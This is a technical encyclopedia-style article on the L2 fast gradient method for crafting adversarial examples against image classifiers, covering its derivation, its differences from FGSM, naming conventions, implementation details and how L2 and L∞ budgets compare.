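# The L2 fast gradient method: how it attacks image classifiers and how it differs from gradient-sign attacks

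## Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method, 2013–2014

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. A changed image usually looks the same to a person, but the classifier (the model that assigns the label) gives it a different label. The L2 fast gradient method makes these images in a single step. It computes how the classifier's error responds to each pixel, then moves the image a fixed distance in the direction that raises the error fastest. It derives from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). FGSM was a faster replacement for an attack from the year before.

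### Pixels, gradients and norms

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, the vector x. Grey images have one number per pixel and colour images have three. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs with d = 3,072, and ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, usually has d = 150,528. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many papers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 on the first scale is about 0.03 on the second.

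The classifier turns x into a probability for each class. A loss function, usually cross-entropy, then measures how poorly these probabilities match the correct label y. Cross-entropy is −log p(y | x), which is zero when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls toward 0. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase it.

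To do that efficiently, the attacker needs the input gradient, g, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network, computes it. A forward pass computes each layer's output from the previous layer's output. A backward pass then starts with the derivative of the loss at the final layer and applies the chain rule, multiplying by each layer's derivative in turn until it reaches the pixels. One backward pass yields all d derivatives, whereas estimating them by changing one pixel value at a time would take about 150,000 runs of the network for an ImageNet picture. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the same calculation on class scores to map which pixels a classifier's decision depends on. They also pointed out that although a deep network is highly non-linear, a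 linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the gradient holds that function's weights. The fast attacks rely on this approximation.

The perturbation, meaning the changed image minus the original, is also a vector of d numbers, and its size can be measured in more than one way. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. If only one pixel value changes by 0.5, both norms are 0.5. If a hundred change by 0.5 each, the L∞ norm is still 0.5 but the L2 norm is 5.

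### What counts as a successful attack

The standard definition of a successful attack has barely changed since 2014. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) say a perturbation succeeds if the classifier's top label for the perturbed image is wrong and the perturbation's norm is at most ε. Interpreting ε, the attacker's budget, requires knowing the norm and the pixel scale. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 today is an L∞ norm of 8/255. The success rate is the share of attacked images that are misclassified.

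A success rate depends on both the attack and the model. If an attack fools a network on 60% of images, at least 60% are vulnerable within the attack's perturbation budget, and a better attack might fool the network on all of them. This matters a good deal for one-step attacks.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. In its taxonomy, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge of it. FGSM and its L2 counterpart are white-box attacks when they use the gradients of the model they are meant to fool. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns the particular wrong label the attacker chose.

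### The slow attack that came first

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). NIST credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar gradient-based method that year, and traces attacks on linear spam filters back to 2004.

Szegedy and colleagues used a targeted attack. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the classifier labelled x + r as l and every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve that problem exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l. They searched for a weight c on the first term at which the classifier's label changed to l. For the minimisation they used L-BFGS, which takes many steps and uses the gradients from past steps to estimate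 how the loss curves. This literature therefore measured perturbations with the L2 norm first, and the sign method, which uses the max norm, came a year later.

The procedure found a close adversarial example for every sample on every network tested. The paper reports the size of the distortion as the root mean square deviation (RMSD), the L2 norm divided by √d. A small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units fell to 0% accuracy on its training images at an average RMSD of 0.058, or an L2 norm of about 1.6. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger distortion, caused no errors in the same network, and raising the standard deviation to 0.3 produced an error rate of only 5%.

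The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples might sit in tiny pockets of very low probability, scattered through image space as densely as the rational numbers are among the reals. There would be a pocket near every image, but random sampling would almost never hit one.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues thought this made the phenomenon more exotic than it is. Their argument needs no neural network at all. Take a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, giving w·x. Perturb the image by η and the output becomes w·x + w·η. Suppose that no pixel value may move by more than ε. The largest possible increase then comes from moving every pixel by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

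η = ε · sign(w)

w·η = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε · m · d

Here m is the average absolute weight. The L∞ norm of the perturbation is ε regardless of image size, but the change in the output grows with d because the many small changes all push the output in the same direction.

If every weight has size 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the aligned perturbation raises the output by 3.92 on an MNIST image, enough to take a logistic classifier from 12% confidence in a label to 87%. If each pixel instead moves by 0.1 in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by 0.14. The ratio is √d, which is 28 for MNIST and about 388 for ImageNet. This largely explains why noise was so harmless in the 2013 experiments.

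Goodfellow and colleagues chose the max norm because of how computers store images. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. They argued that a classifier should not respond to a perturbation if every element of it is smaller than that precision. This limit applies to each pixel separately, so it is naturally expressed as a bound on the largest single change rather than on the L2 norm.

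The step from "grows with d" to "large images are more vulnerable" assumes that m stays constant as d increases, which it generally doesn't. Standard initialisation makes the weights smaller when a unit has more inputs, to keep its output in a reasonable range. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2018) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, for many common architectures at initialisation, the sum of the absolute input derivatives grows as √d, rather than linearly as the 2014 argument predicted. The effect is weaker but still increases with d, and the gap between aligned and random perturbations remains.

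Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, went further and called the formal argument unconvincing. They constructed classes of images on which linear models have no such weakness, so although high dimension makes the attack possible, it cannot alone explain why it works. They proposed a geometric explanation instead, in which real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A class boundary can separate the training data correctly but lie tilted so close to that sheet that a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. In their analysis of linear classifiers, strong adversarial examples appear when weak regularisation lets the model overfit by tilting its boundary.

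### The fast gradient sign method

The linear argument also suggests an attack. Near the image x, the loss J of a network with weights θ is roughly J(x) + g·η, which is a linear function of the perturbation with g in the place of w. The same reasoning gives the best perturbation within an L∞ budget of ε, and hence the attacked image x′:

g = ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The attacker runs the network forwards once and backwards once, replaces each derivative with +1 or −1 according to its sign, multiplies by ε and adds the result to the image. Pixels with derivatives of 0.9 and 0.0001 therefore change by the same amount. The L2 fast gradient method instead keeps the derivatives' proportions and fixes the step's overall L2 length. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step to reduce it.

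Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, explained that FGSM is "fast" because it needs only one call to backpropagation and no iterative search. They also warned that it does not guarantee a misclassification. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, likewise contrasted FGSM with L-BFGS, noting that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation. It uses the full perturbation budget on every image, even when a fraction of that budget would have caused a misclassification.

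Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results for untargeted FGSM:

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear, no hidden layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

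A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs, so a maxout network is made of linear pieces. An RBF unit responds only to inputs near a particular point and is far from linear. The RBF network still made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence in them. The 2014 paper cites this as support for the linear explanation.

The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, about 64 times the 8-bit precision that motivated the max norm. The justification for this larger change was that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so a classifier ought to tolerate it, and people read the attacked digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is on a different scale because preprocessing had given the data a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The precision argument fits the paper's ImageNet demonstration much better. There, an ε of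 0.007, equivalent to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a Google classifier, gave to a photograph of a panda.

### Exact for logistic regression, approximate for deep networks

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other perturbation with an L∞ norm of ε increases the loss more. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), where w is the weight vector and b is a constant. Its gradient with respect to the image x is −y·w multiplied by a positive number. That number changes from image to image, but the signs of the gradient don't, so the best direction at x stays the best throughout the step. The loss depends on the image only through w·x, and the sign step moves w·x as far in the harmful direction as the limit ε allows. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, its error rate was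 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits attacked with ε = 0.25.

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image moves because hidden units switch on and off, so the signs computed at x may be wrong halfway through the step. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. When Goodfellow and colleagues followed one MNIST digit along its FGSM direction, the scores of the ten classes changed almost linearly and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε, which suggests that the adversarial region was not a tiny pocket. But when Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a later Google network, on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, FGSM halved its accuracy at the smallest values of ε but did hardly any further damage until ε reached 32 on the 0–255 scale. If the network were close to linear over that distance, larger steps should have kept reducing its accuracy.

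Salvatore and colleagues make the related criticism that the linear theory does not easily explain why attacks with many small steps do so much better than FGSM. Neither they nor Gorton and Lewis (2025) see a consensus on why adversarial examples exist. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis suspect that they arise because networks pack more features into their layers than the layers have dimensions.

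*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one step can be enough to change the label given by an untrained two-class convolutional network with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. With high probability, the output at a given image is at most some constant a in absolute value, the gradient of the output has an L2 norm of at least C, and that gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. If the output is positive, a step of length 2a/C directly against the gradient, without taking signs, therefore lowers it by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output becomes negative and the label changes. The required step length does not grow with the number of pixels, although the L2 norm of a typical image does.

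## How the L2 step is built, 2014–2016

FGSM is the best single step against a linear loss when the budget limits the change to each pixel. The L2 fast gradient method solves the same problem when the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Several groups worked out this step in 2015 and 2016, mostly in research on training, and gave it different names.

### From a limit on length to a step

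Call the perturbation δ (the 2014 FGSM paper wrote η). The starting point is the same linear approximation as for FGSM:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ

The attacker cannot change J(x), so the problem is to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖₂, the L2 norm of δ, at or below ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths:

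g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε · ‖g‖₂

The first "≤" becomes an equality only if δ points in the same direction as g, and the second only if δ uses the whole budget. Exactly one perturbation does both:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The L2 fast gradient method divides g by its own L2 length, which gives a vector of length 1, and multiplies the result by ε, the perturbation budget. Under the linear approximation, this raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. As with FGSM, the step is exact for logistic regression. It moves w·x by ε‖w‖₂, the most that any perturbation of L2 length ε can.

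With an L∞ budget, the same problem has the solution δ = ε · sign(g), which is FGSM. The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. If a pixel's derivative is zero, neither direction is better, and the convention sign(0) = 0 leaves the pixel unchanged.

Both steps are cases of one formula. The Lp norm of δ is (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p). It gives the L2 norm when p = 2, the L∞ norm in the limit p → ∞, and the sum of absolute changes when p = 1. Hölder's inequality extends Cauchy–Schwarz to all these norms:

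g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The Lq norm is called the dual of the Lp norm. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the two sides are equal when each δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and |δᵢ|ᵖ is proportional to |gᵢ|^q. The size of δᵢ must then be proportional to |gᵢ|^(q/p), and q/p equals q − 1. Scaling the result to an Lp norm of ε gives

δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

with every operation applied pixel by pixel. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, obtained this solution with Lagrange multipliers, and *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) has the full proof from Hölder's inequality.

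Setting p = 2 makes q = 2 and the exponent 1. Since sign(g) · |g| is g, the formula reduces to ε · g/‖g‖₂. As p → ∞, q falls to 1 and the exponent falls to 0, so the bracket becomes 1 for every pixel with a non-zero derivative, which leaves ε · sign(g).

The exponent q − 1, which equals 1/(p − 1), controls how strongly the step concentrates on the pixels that affect the loss most. If one pixel's derivative is three times another's, the first pixel moves nine times as far as the second at p = 1.5, three times as far at p = 2, 1.44 times as far at p = 4, and equally far under FGSM.

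### A worked example with four pixels

For a four-pixel image with input gradient g = (3, −1, 1, −1), an L∞ budget of 0.1 gives the sign step (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). This step has an L2 norm of √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2, so an L2 budget of 0.2 makes the comparison with the L2 method fair. The gradient's L2 norm is √(9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = √12, or about 3.46. The L2 step multiplies every derivative by 0.2/3.46, or about 0.058, which gives (0.173, −0.058, 0.058, −0.058).

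The two steps have the same length and raise and lower the same pixels, but the L2 step puts most of its change into the first pixel. By the linear approximation, the sign step should raise the loss by 0.6 and the L2 step by 0.69, about 15% more. However, the L2 step changes the first pixel by 0.173, which exceeds the L∞ budget of 0.1. Shrinking the step to fit that budget would reduce the rise to 0.4. So each step works better under its own norm. The two steps point in exactly the same direction only if all the non-zero derivatives have the same absolute value.

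### Dividing by the norm is optimal only for L2

Replacing the L2 norm in the formula with the Lp norm that measures the budget always gives a step of the right size, but in general the step has the best direction only when p = 2.

This is clearest with an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Each unit of the budget used on pixel i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker should use all of it on the pixel with the largest absolute derivative. If several pixels tie for the largest, any split among them is equally good. The general formula gives the same result because its exponent grows without limit as p → 1, which sends the bracket to zero for every pixel with a smaller absolute derivative. In the example, an L1 budget of 0.4 gives (0.4, 0, 0, 0) and a predicted rise of 1.2. Some papers instead use ε · g/‖g‖₁ under the name "FGM-L1". That formula gives (0.2, −0.067, 0.067,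 −0.067) and a predicted rise of 0.8, a third less than the best step achieves.

Lyu and colleagues and *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) both derived the one-pixel solution in November 2015, but printed it without the sign. Anyone copying their formulas would always make the pixel brighter, even where the attack needs it darker. Version 2.1.0 of CleverHans, an open-source library of reference attacks, also has an error in the L1 option of its momentum attack, a many-step method, where it divides by the sum of absolute values. According to *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, by 2019 the library's projected gradient descent attack used the correct solution and split the budget equally between tied pixels. Even the correct solution needs an adjustment for real images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel can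 change by more than 1, so the rest of a larger L1 budget has to go to the next most sensitive pixels.

The same mistake is possible with the L∞ norm. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested a step they called "fast grad. L∞", which divides the gradient by its largest absolute derivative. This step points in the same direction as the L2 step and differs only in length, so it isn't FGSM, despite its name. For the four-pixel image, it gives the shrunken L2 step described above, with its predicted rise of 0.4.

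| Step | Budget | Perturbation | L2 norm | L∞ norm | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞, 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Gradient divided by its L∞ norm | L∞, 0.1 | (0.1, −0.033, 0.033, −0.033) | 0.115 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| L2 fast gradient method | L2, 0.2 | (0.173, −0.058, 0.058, −0.058) | 0.2 | 0.173 | 0.69 |
| Optimal L1 step | L1, 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
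| Gradient divided by its L1 norm | L1, 0.4 | (0.2, −0.067, 0.067, −0.067) | 0.231 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

### What is lost by taking the sign

FGSM changes background pixels that barely affect the loss by the same amount as pixels in the middle of the object. In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) argued that to keep distortion small, an attacker should change the pixels with large derivatives most. They compared FGSM with a step along the raw gradient, which has the same direction as the L2 step. The FGSM perturbations covered almost the whole image, including the background, while the raw-gradient perturbations were more concentrated.

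The raw-gradient images also scored higher on a similarity measure that Rozsa and colleagues designed to match human perception. The measure aligns the two images and then compares their brightness, contrast and structure. For one photograph of a goldfish, however, the paper counted both attacks as failures because they distorted the image too much. FGSM had changed GoogLeNet's label to "starfish", and the raw gradient had changed it to "loggerhead turtle".

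Keeping the proportions can also make a perturbation easier to interpret. Lyu and colleagues applied L2 steps to ten MNIST digits, using a network with sigmoid units. With a step of length 1, the digits looked unchanged. With a step of length 10, the 2 lost part of its shape and looked more like a 7, the 3 looked more like an 8, and the 6 lost one stroke and gained another, which made it look more like a 5.

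Their explanation starts from the chain rule. For a softmax classifier trained with cross-entropy, the input gradient is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, multiplied by the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the pixels. When the network gives two digits similar probabilities, that difference has a large negative entry for the correct digit and a large positive one for the other. The step then erases strokes of the correct digit and draws strokes of the other. Goodfellow and colleagues, by contrast, found that the sign pattern for telling 3s from 7s was not readily recognisable as related to those digits. The two papers used different models, and ten digits are not many, so this contrast is only suggestive.

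Huang and colleagues compared the two steps more directly by attacking LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with perturbations of equal L2 norm, up to a norm of 4. The L2 step reduced accuracy significantly more than the sign step, as expected from the derivation when perturbation size is measured by the L2 norm.

### The algorithm

In practice the attack takes a few lines of code. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an implementation looks like this:

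```
1  t  ← true or predicted label; if targeted, the desired label
2  g  ← gradient of the loss J(x, t) with respect to x
3  if targeted: g ← −g
4  n  ← max(‖g‖₂, tiny constant), separately for each image
5  x′ ← x + ε · g / n
6  x′ ← clip(x′, 0, 1)
```

Converting the gradient into a step costs almost nothing, so the L2 method is as fast as FGSM.

Kurakin and colleagues advise against using the true label in an untargeted attack when testing a model for robustness, although it is the obvious choice. A one-step attack transforms the image in a simple and predictable way, so if it uses the true label, a model trained on attacked images can learn to recognise the transformation and infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues call this "label leaking". After training on FGSM images, their Inception v3 network correctly classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet pictures but 88.7% of pictures attacked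 with FGSM at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. Other one-step methods that use the true label showed a weaker effect.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" (2016) recommends computing the gradient with the label the model predicts, which is the default in CleverHans. If the model has already misclassified the clean image, however, the step pushes it away from its wrong answer and may correct the error. For the paper's targeted attacks, the target is either a random class or the one the model considers least likely.

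**Loss.** The choice of loss matters less than it seems. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, replaced the cross-entropy −log p with log(1 − p) in their untargeted attacks, where p is the probability of the correct label. The gradients are

−∇p / p for cross-entropy

−∇p / (1 − p) for the alternative

Both gradients are positive multiples of −∇p. Dividing by the norm or taking the sign removes the positive factor, so in exact arithmetic the two losses produce the same attack. The same holds for any loss that depends only on p and falls smoothly as p rises.

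In floating-point arithmetic, the results can differ when the classifier is very confident. In two-class logistic regression, the cross-entropy gradient has length (1 − p)‖w‖₂ and the alternative has length p‖w‖₂. At p = 0.999 the first is about a thousand times smaller, and it becomes zero if p rounds to 1.

Huang and colleagues also tried stepping along the difference between the gradients of a wrong class's output and the correct class's output, instead of along the loss gradient. For each wrong class, they computed the length of the shortest step that would make the two linearised outputs equal, which is the gap between the outputs divided by the dual norm of the gradient difference. They then chose the class with the shortest step. On MNIST, this was slightly but consistently more effective than using the loss gradient. They did not use it for training because it needs the gradient of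 every class's output, which takes about ten times as much computation with ten classes.

Implementations reverse the step for targeted attacks in different but equivalent ways. Liu and colleagues subtract the step from the image, the momentum attack in CleverHans negates the loss, and MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.gradient_method* negates the gradient before normalising it.

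Unless the attack divides the gradient by its L2 norm, the length of the step depends on how confident the classifier is. In the logistic example, an image classified with 50% confidence would move 500 times as far as one classified with 99.9% confidence, so the images that most need a large step would barely move. AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks* shows that after normalisation every image moves by exactly ε before clipping, and that the success rate rises substantially.

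The code must compute a separate gradient norm for each image. Libraries process images in batches, and a norm function called carelessly treats the whole batch as one long vector. Suppose two images have gradients of length 3 and 4. The batch norm is 5, so with ε = 1 the images would move by 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 1 each. With N images in the batch, the root-mean-square step is only ε/√N, which makes the attack look weaker than it is. FGSM avoids this problem because it treats each pixel separately. To prevent the error, AI Village flattens each image into its own row before normalising, and CleverHans sums over every axis except the batch axis.

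If every derivative is zero, the formula divides zero by zero. The momentum attack in CleverHans prevents this by replacing any sum of squares below 10⁻¹² with 10⁻¹², so it never divides by a norm less than 10⁻⁶. This guard would also shorten some well-defined steps if it were applied directly to the input gradient. For example, a gradient of length 10⁻⁸ would produce a step of only ε/100. The momentum attack largely avoids this by first dividing the gradient by its mean absolute value.

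**Clipping.** The step can push pixels outside the valid range, so the last line clips them to the nearest valid value, which shortens the perturbation. Suppose the four pixels in the worked example have the values (0.9, 0, 0.5, 0.5). The first can rise by only 0.1 and the second cannot fall at all, so clipping cuts the L2 step from a length of 0.2 to 0.129. Clipping also reduces the sign step's L2 length, but its L∞ norm stays at 0.1 because one pixel still moves by the full amount. Clipping shortens perturbations more on MNIST images than on most others because so many of their pixels are already completely black.

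An attacker who wants to use the whole L2 budget therefore has to rescale the step to account for clipping. Foolbox, another attack library, offers random-noise attacks that have a fixed L2 norm after clipping, but its documentation lists no such version of the L2 fast gradient attack.

Saving the result as an ordinary image file also loses some of the perturbation, because it rounds pixel values to whole levels from 0 to 255. The formula does not include this loss. With ε = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, the root-mean-square change is 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3 levels. Any pixel whose derivative is less than about a fifth of the root-mean-square derivative moves by less than half a level, so rounding restores its original value. Rounding does not affect an FGSM step of 8/255, because it moves each pixel by a whole number of levels.

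### Who named it what

The 2014 FGSM paper already included the idea of keeping the gradient's proportions. Goodfellow and colleagues mention "addition of the scaled gradient" as an alternative they tried during training, though they did not name it. Its appeal was that training could take into account how the attack would respond to a change in the weights. This is impossible when training on FGSM images because the derivative of the sign function is either zero or undefined.

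Later work, including that of Kurakin and colleagues and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), usually credits the normalised step to Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. This is only partly right, because the main method in the 2015 paper follows a different gradient. It searches for the perturbation of L2 norm at most ε that most changes the model's predicted probabilities, whatever the correct label is. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

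The divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction. Miyato and colleagues therefore shift the image slightly in a random direction, compute the gradient of the divergence at that point, and divide it by its L2 norm. They can repeat this to refine the direction, although one round was enough in their experiments. They then multiply the result by ε. The documentation *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) treats this as a separate method and notes that its purpose is to smooth a model during training, not to cause misclassifications. One of the baselines in Miyato and colleagues' paper, adversarial training with the ordinary loss and an L2 limit, does match the L2 fast gradient method.

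Huang and colleagues made this distinction at the time. They derived the L2, L∞ and L1 steps from one problem, identified the L∞ step as FGSM, and noted that the 2015 smoothing paper had used the L2 norm with a different objective. Their formulas use the derivative of the correct label's probability, which the attacker wants to lower, but omit the needed minus sign. In the same month, Lyu and colleagues called training with the L2 step "standard gradient regularization", a name that describes the training's effect on the model rather than the attack.

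In 2016 Rozsa and colleagues named their raw-gradient version of the attack "fast gradient value". The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives its perturbation as the gradient, with no limit on any pixel. When the attacker has a fixed budget, this differs from the L2 method, which rescales the gradient to fit that budget. But if the attacker searches along the gradient for the smallest step that changes the label, the gradient's original length doesn't matter and both methods find the same image.

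Kurakin and colleagues named the normalised step "fast grad. L2" in a list of one-step methods for adversarial training. Liu and colleagues, who studied whether attacks made on one model fool others, called the step "fast gradient" (FG) and called FGSM "fast gradient sign" (FGS). Their formula allows any norm that matches the measure of distortion. They measured distortion by root mean square deviation (RMSD), so the norm is L2.

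"Fast gradient method" (FGM) is the most common name in software and also the most ambiguous. CleverHans adopted it for a single attack that accepts the L∞, L1 or L2 norm, because "sign" no longer described every case. Its default is the L∞ norm with ε = 0.3, so a user who runs the fast gradient method without changing the settings gets FGSM. In Foolbox, FGM means only the L2 attack, and FGSM is a separate one. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, print the FGSM equation without the sign function, which gives the fast gradient value instead. A result for "FGM with ε = 0.3" could refer to a change of 0.3 in every pixel or to a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.3. On an MNIST image, the first is up to 28 times as long as the second.

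## What an L2 budget means and how to compare it with an L∞ budget

An L∞ budget of 0.3 lets every pixel value in an image change by up to 0.3, whereas an L2 budget of 0.3 limits the L2 norm of all the changes together. Anyone comparing FGSM with the L2 fast gradient method therefore has to choose which L2 budget to match with each L∞ budget, and that choice can determine which attack looks stronger.

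### The length of a sign step

FGSM moves each of the d pixel values by ε, so the squared changes add up to dε², and the L2 length of the step is

‖ε · sign(g)‖₂ = ε√d

Derivatives of exactly zero make the step slightly shorter. The table below converts three common L∞ budgets and compares them with L2 budgets for the same datasets, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets are the reference values in the benchmark from *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026). For MNIST, the L∞ budget of 0.3 is the CleverHans default, and 1.5 is the L2 limit at which *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) compared defended networks.

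| Dataset | d | L∞ budget | L2 length of the full sign step | Customary L2 budget | Length ÷ L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The usual L2 budgets are much smaller than the L2 length of a gradient-sign step. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attack change all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255, while an L2 budget of 0.5 lets it change only 254 of them by that much. But the L2 budget also lets an attack change a single pixel value by 0.5, which is half the range from black to white and 16 times what the L∞ budget allows. Each budget therefore permits some perturbations that the other forbids. This is true of any L2 budget between 0.031 (8/255) and 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.031 or less permits only perturbations that the L∞ budget also permits,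 and one of 1.74 or more permits every perturbation that the L∞ budget does.

What an L2 budget allows also depends on the size of the image. In one experiment, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels. Enlarging a perturbation to 256 pixels per side in the same way repeats each change 64 times, which multiplies its L2 norm by eight and leaves its L∞ norm unchanged. An L2 budget of 0.5 would have to become 4 to allow the enlarged perturbation. The usual budgets roughly follow this rule. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has seven times as many pixels per side as a CIFAR-10 image, which would turn 0.5 into 3.5, and the usual ImageNet budget is 3.0.

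### Pixel scales

Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies both norms by 255, so an L2 budget of 0.5 becomes 127.5. Papers don't always state the scale. The benchmark *VanillaBench* (2026) labels the same CIFAR-10 L∞ budget "ε = 8" in one place and "8/255" in another, and gives its L2 budget as 0.5. The 8 is on the 0–255 scale and the 0.5 is on the 0–1 scale, so comparing them directly would introduce an error of a factor of 255.

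Normalisation causes a less obvious error. Many classifiers subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation s. If the attacker measures the perturbation after normalisation, a perturbation of length ε has length sε in the original image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, for example, report their training budgets in normalised units with s of about 0.2, so a budget of 0.5 in those units would be about 0.1 on the 0–1 scale.

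If the colour channels have different standard deviations s, normalisation also changes the direction of the L2 step. By the chain rule, if g is the gradient with respect to the pixel values, the gradient with respect to the normalised values is s·g. Converting the step back to pixel values multiplies it by s again, so the change in the image is proportional to s²·g, and the channels with the largest s get a larger share of the change than they have in g. The sign step keeps its signs, but its size in pixel values varies by channel. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) avoids the problem by treating normalisation as part of the classifier, so that the attack and its budget both apply to the 0–1 image.

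### The angle between the two steps

How much the choice of budget matters depends on how different the two directions are. The dot product of g and sign(g) is the sum of the absolute derivatives, ‖g‖₁, and the sign vector has length √d. The angle θ between the steps therefore satisfies

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂ √d)

For the four-pixel gradient g = (3, −1, 1, −1), the cosine of the angle between the L2 step and the sign step is 6/(3.46 × 2) = 0.866, so the angle is 30°. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) prove in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* that the angle between the L2 step and the best Lp step never shrinks as p rises from 2. In this example, the angle is 0° at p = 2, about 20° at p = 4 and 30° for the sign step (p = ∞).

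Mehouachi and Jabari use the same two norms to estimate how many pixels carry the gradient. They adapted their measure, the participation ratio, from one that physicists use to describe how widely an electron spreads over a material:

PR = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)² = d · cos²θ

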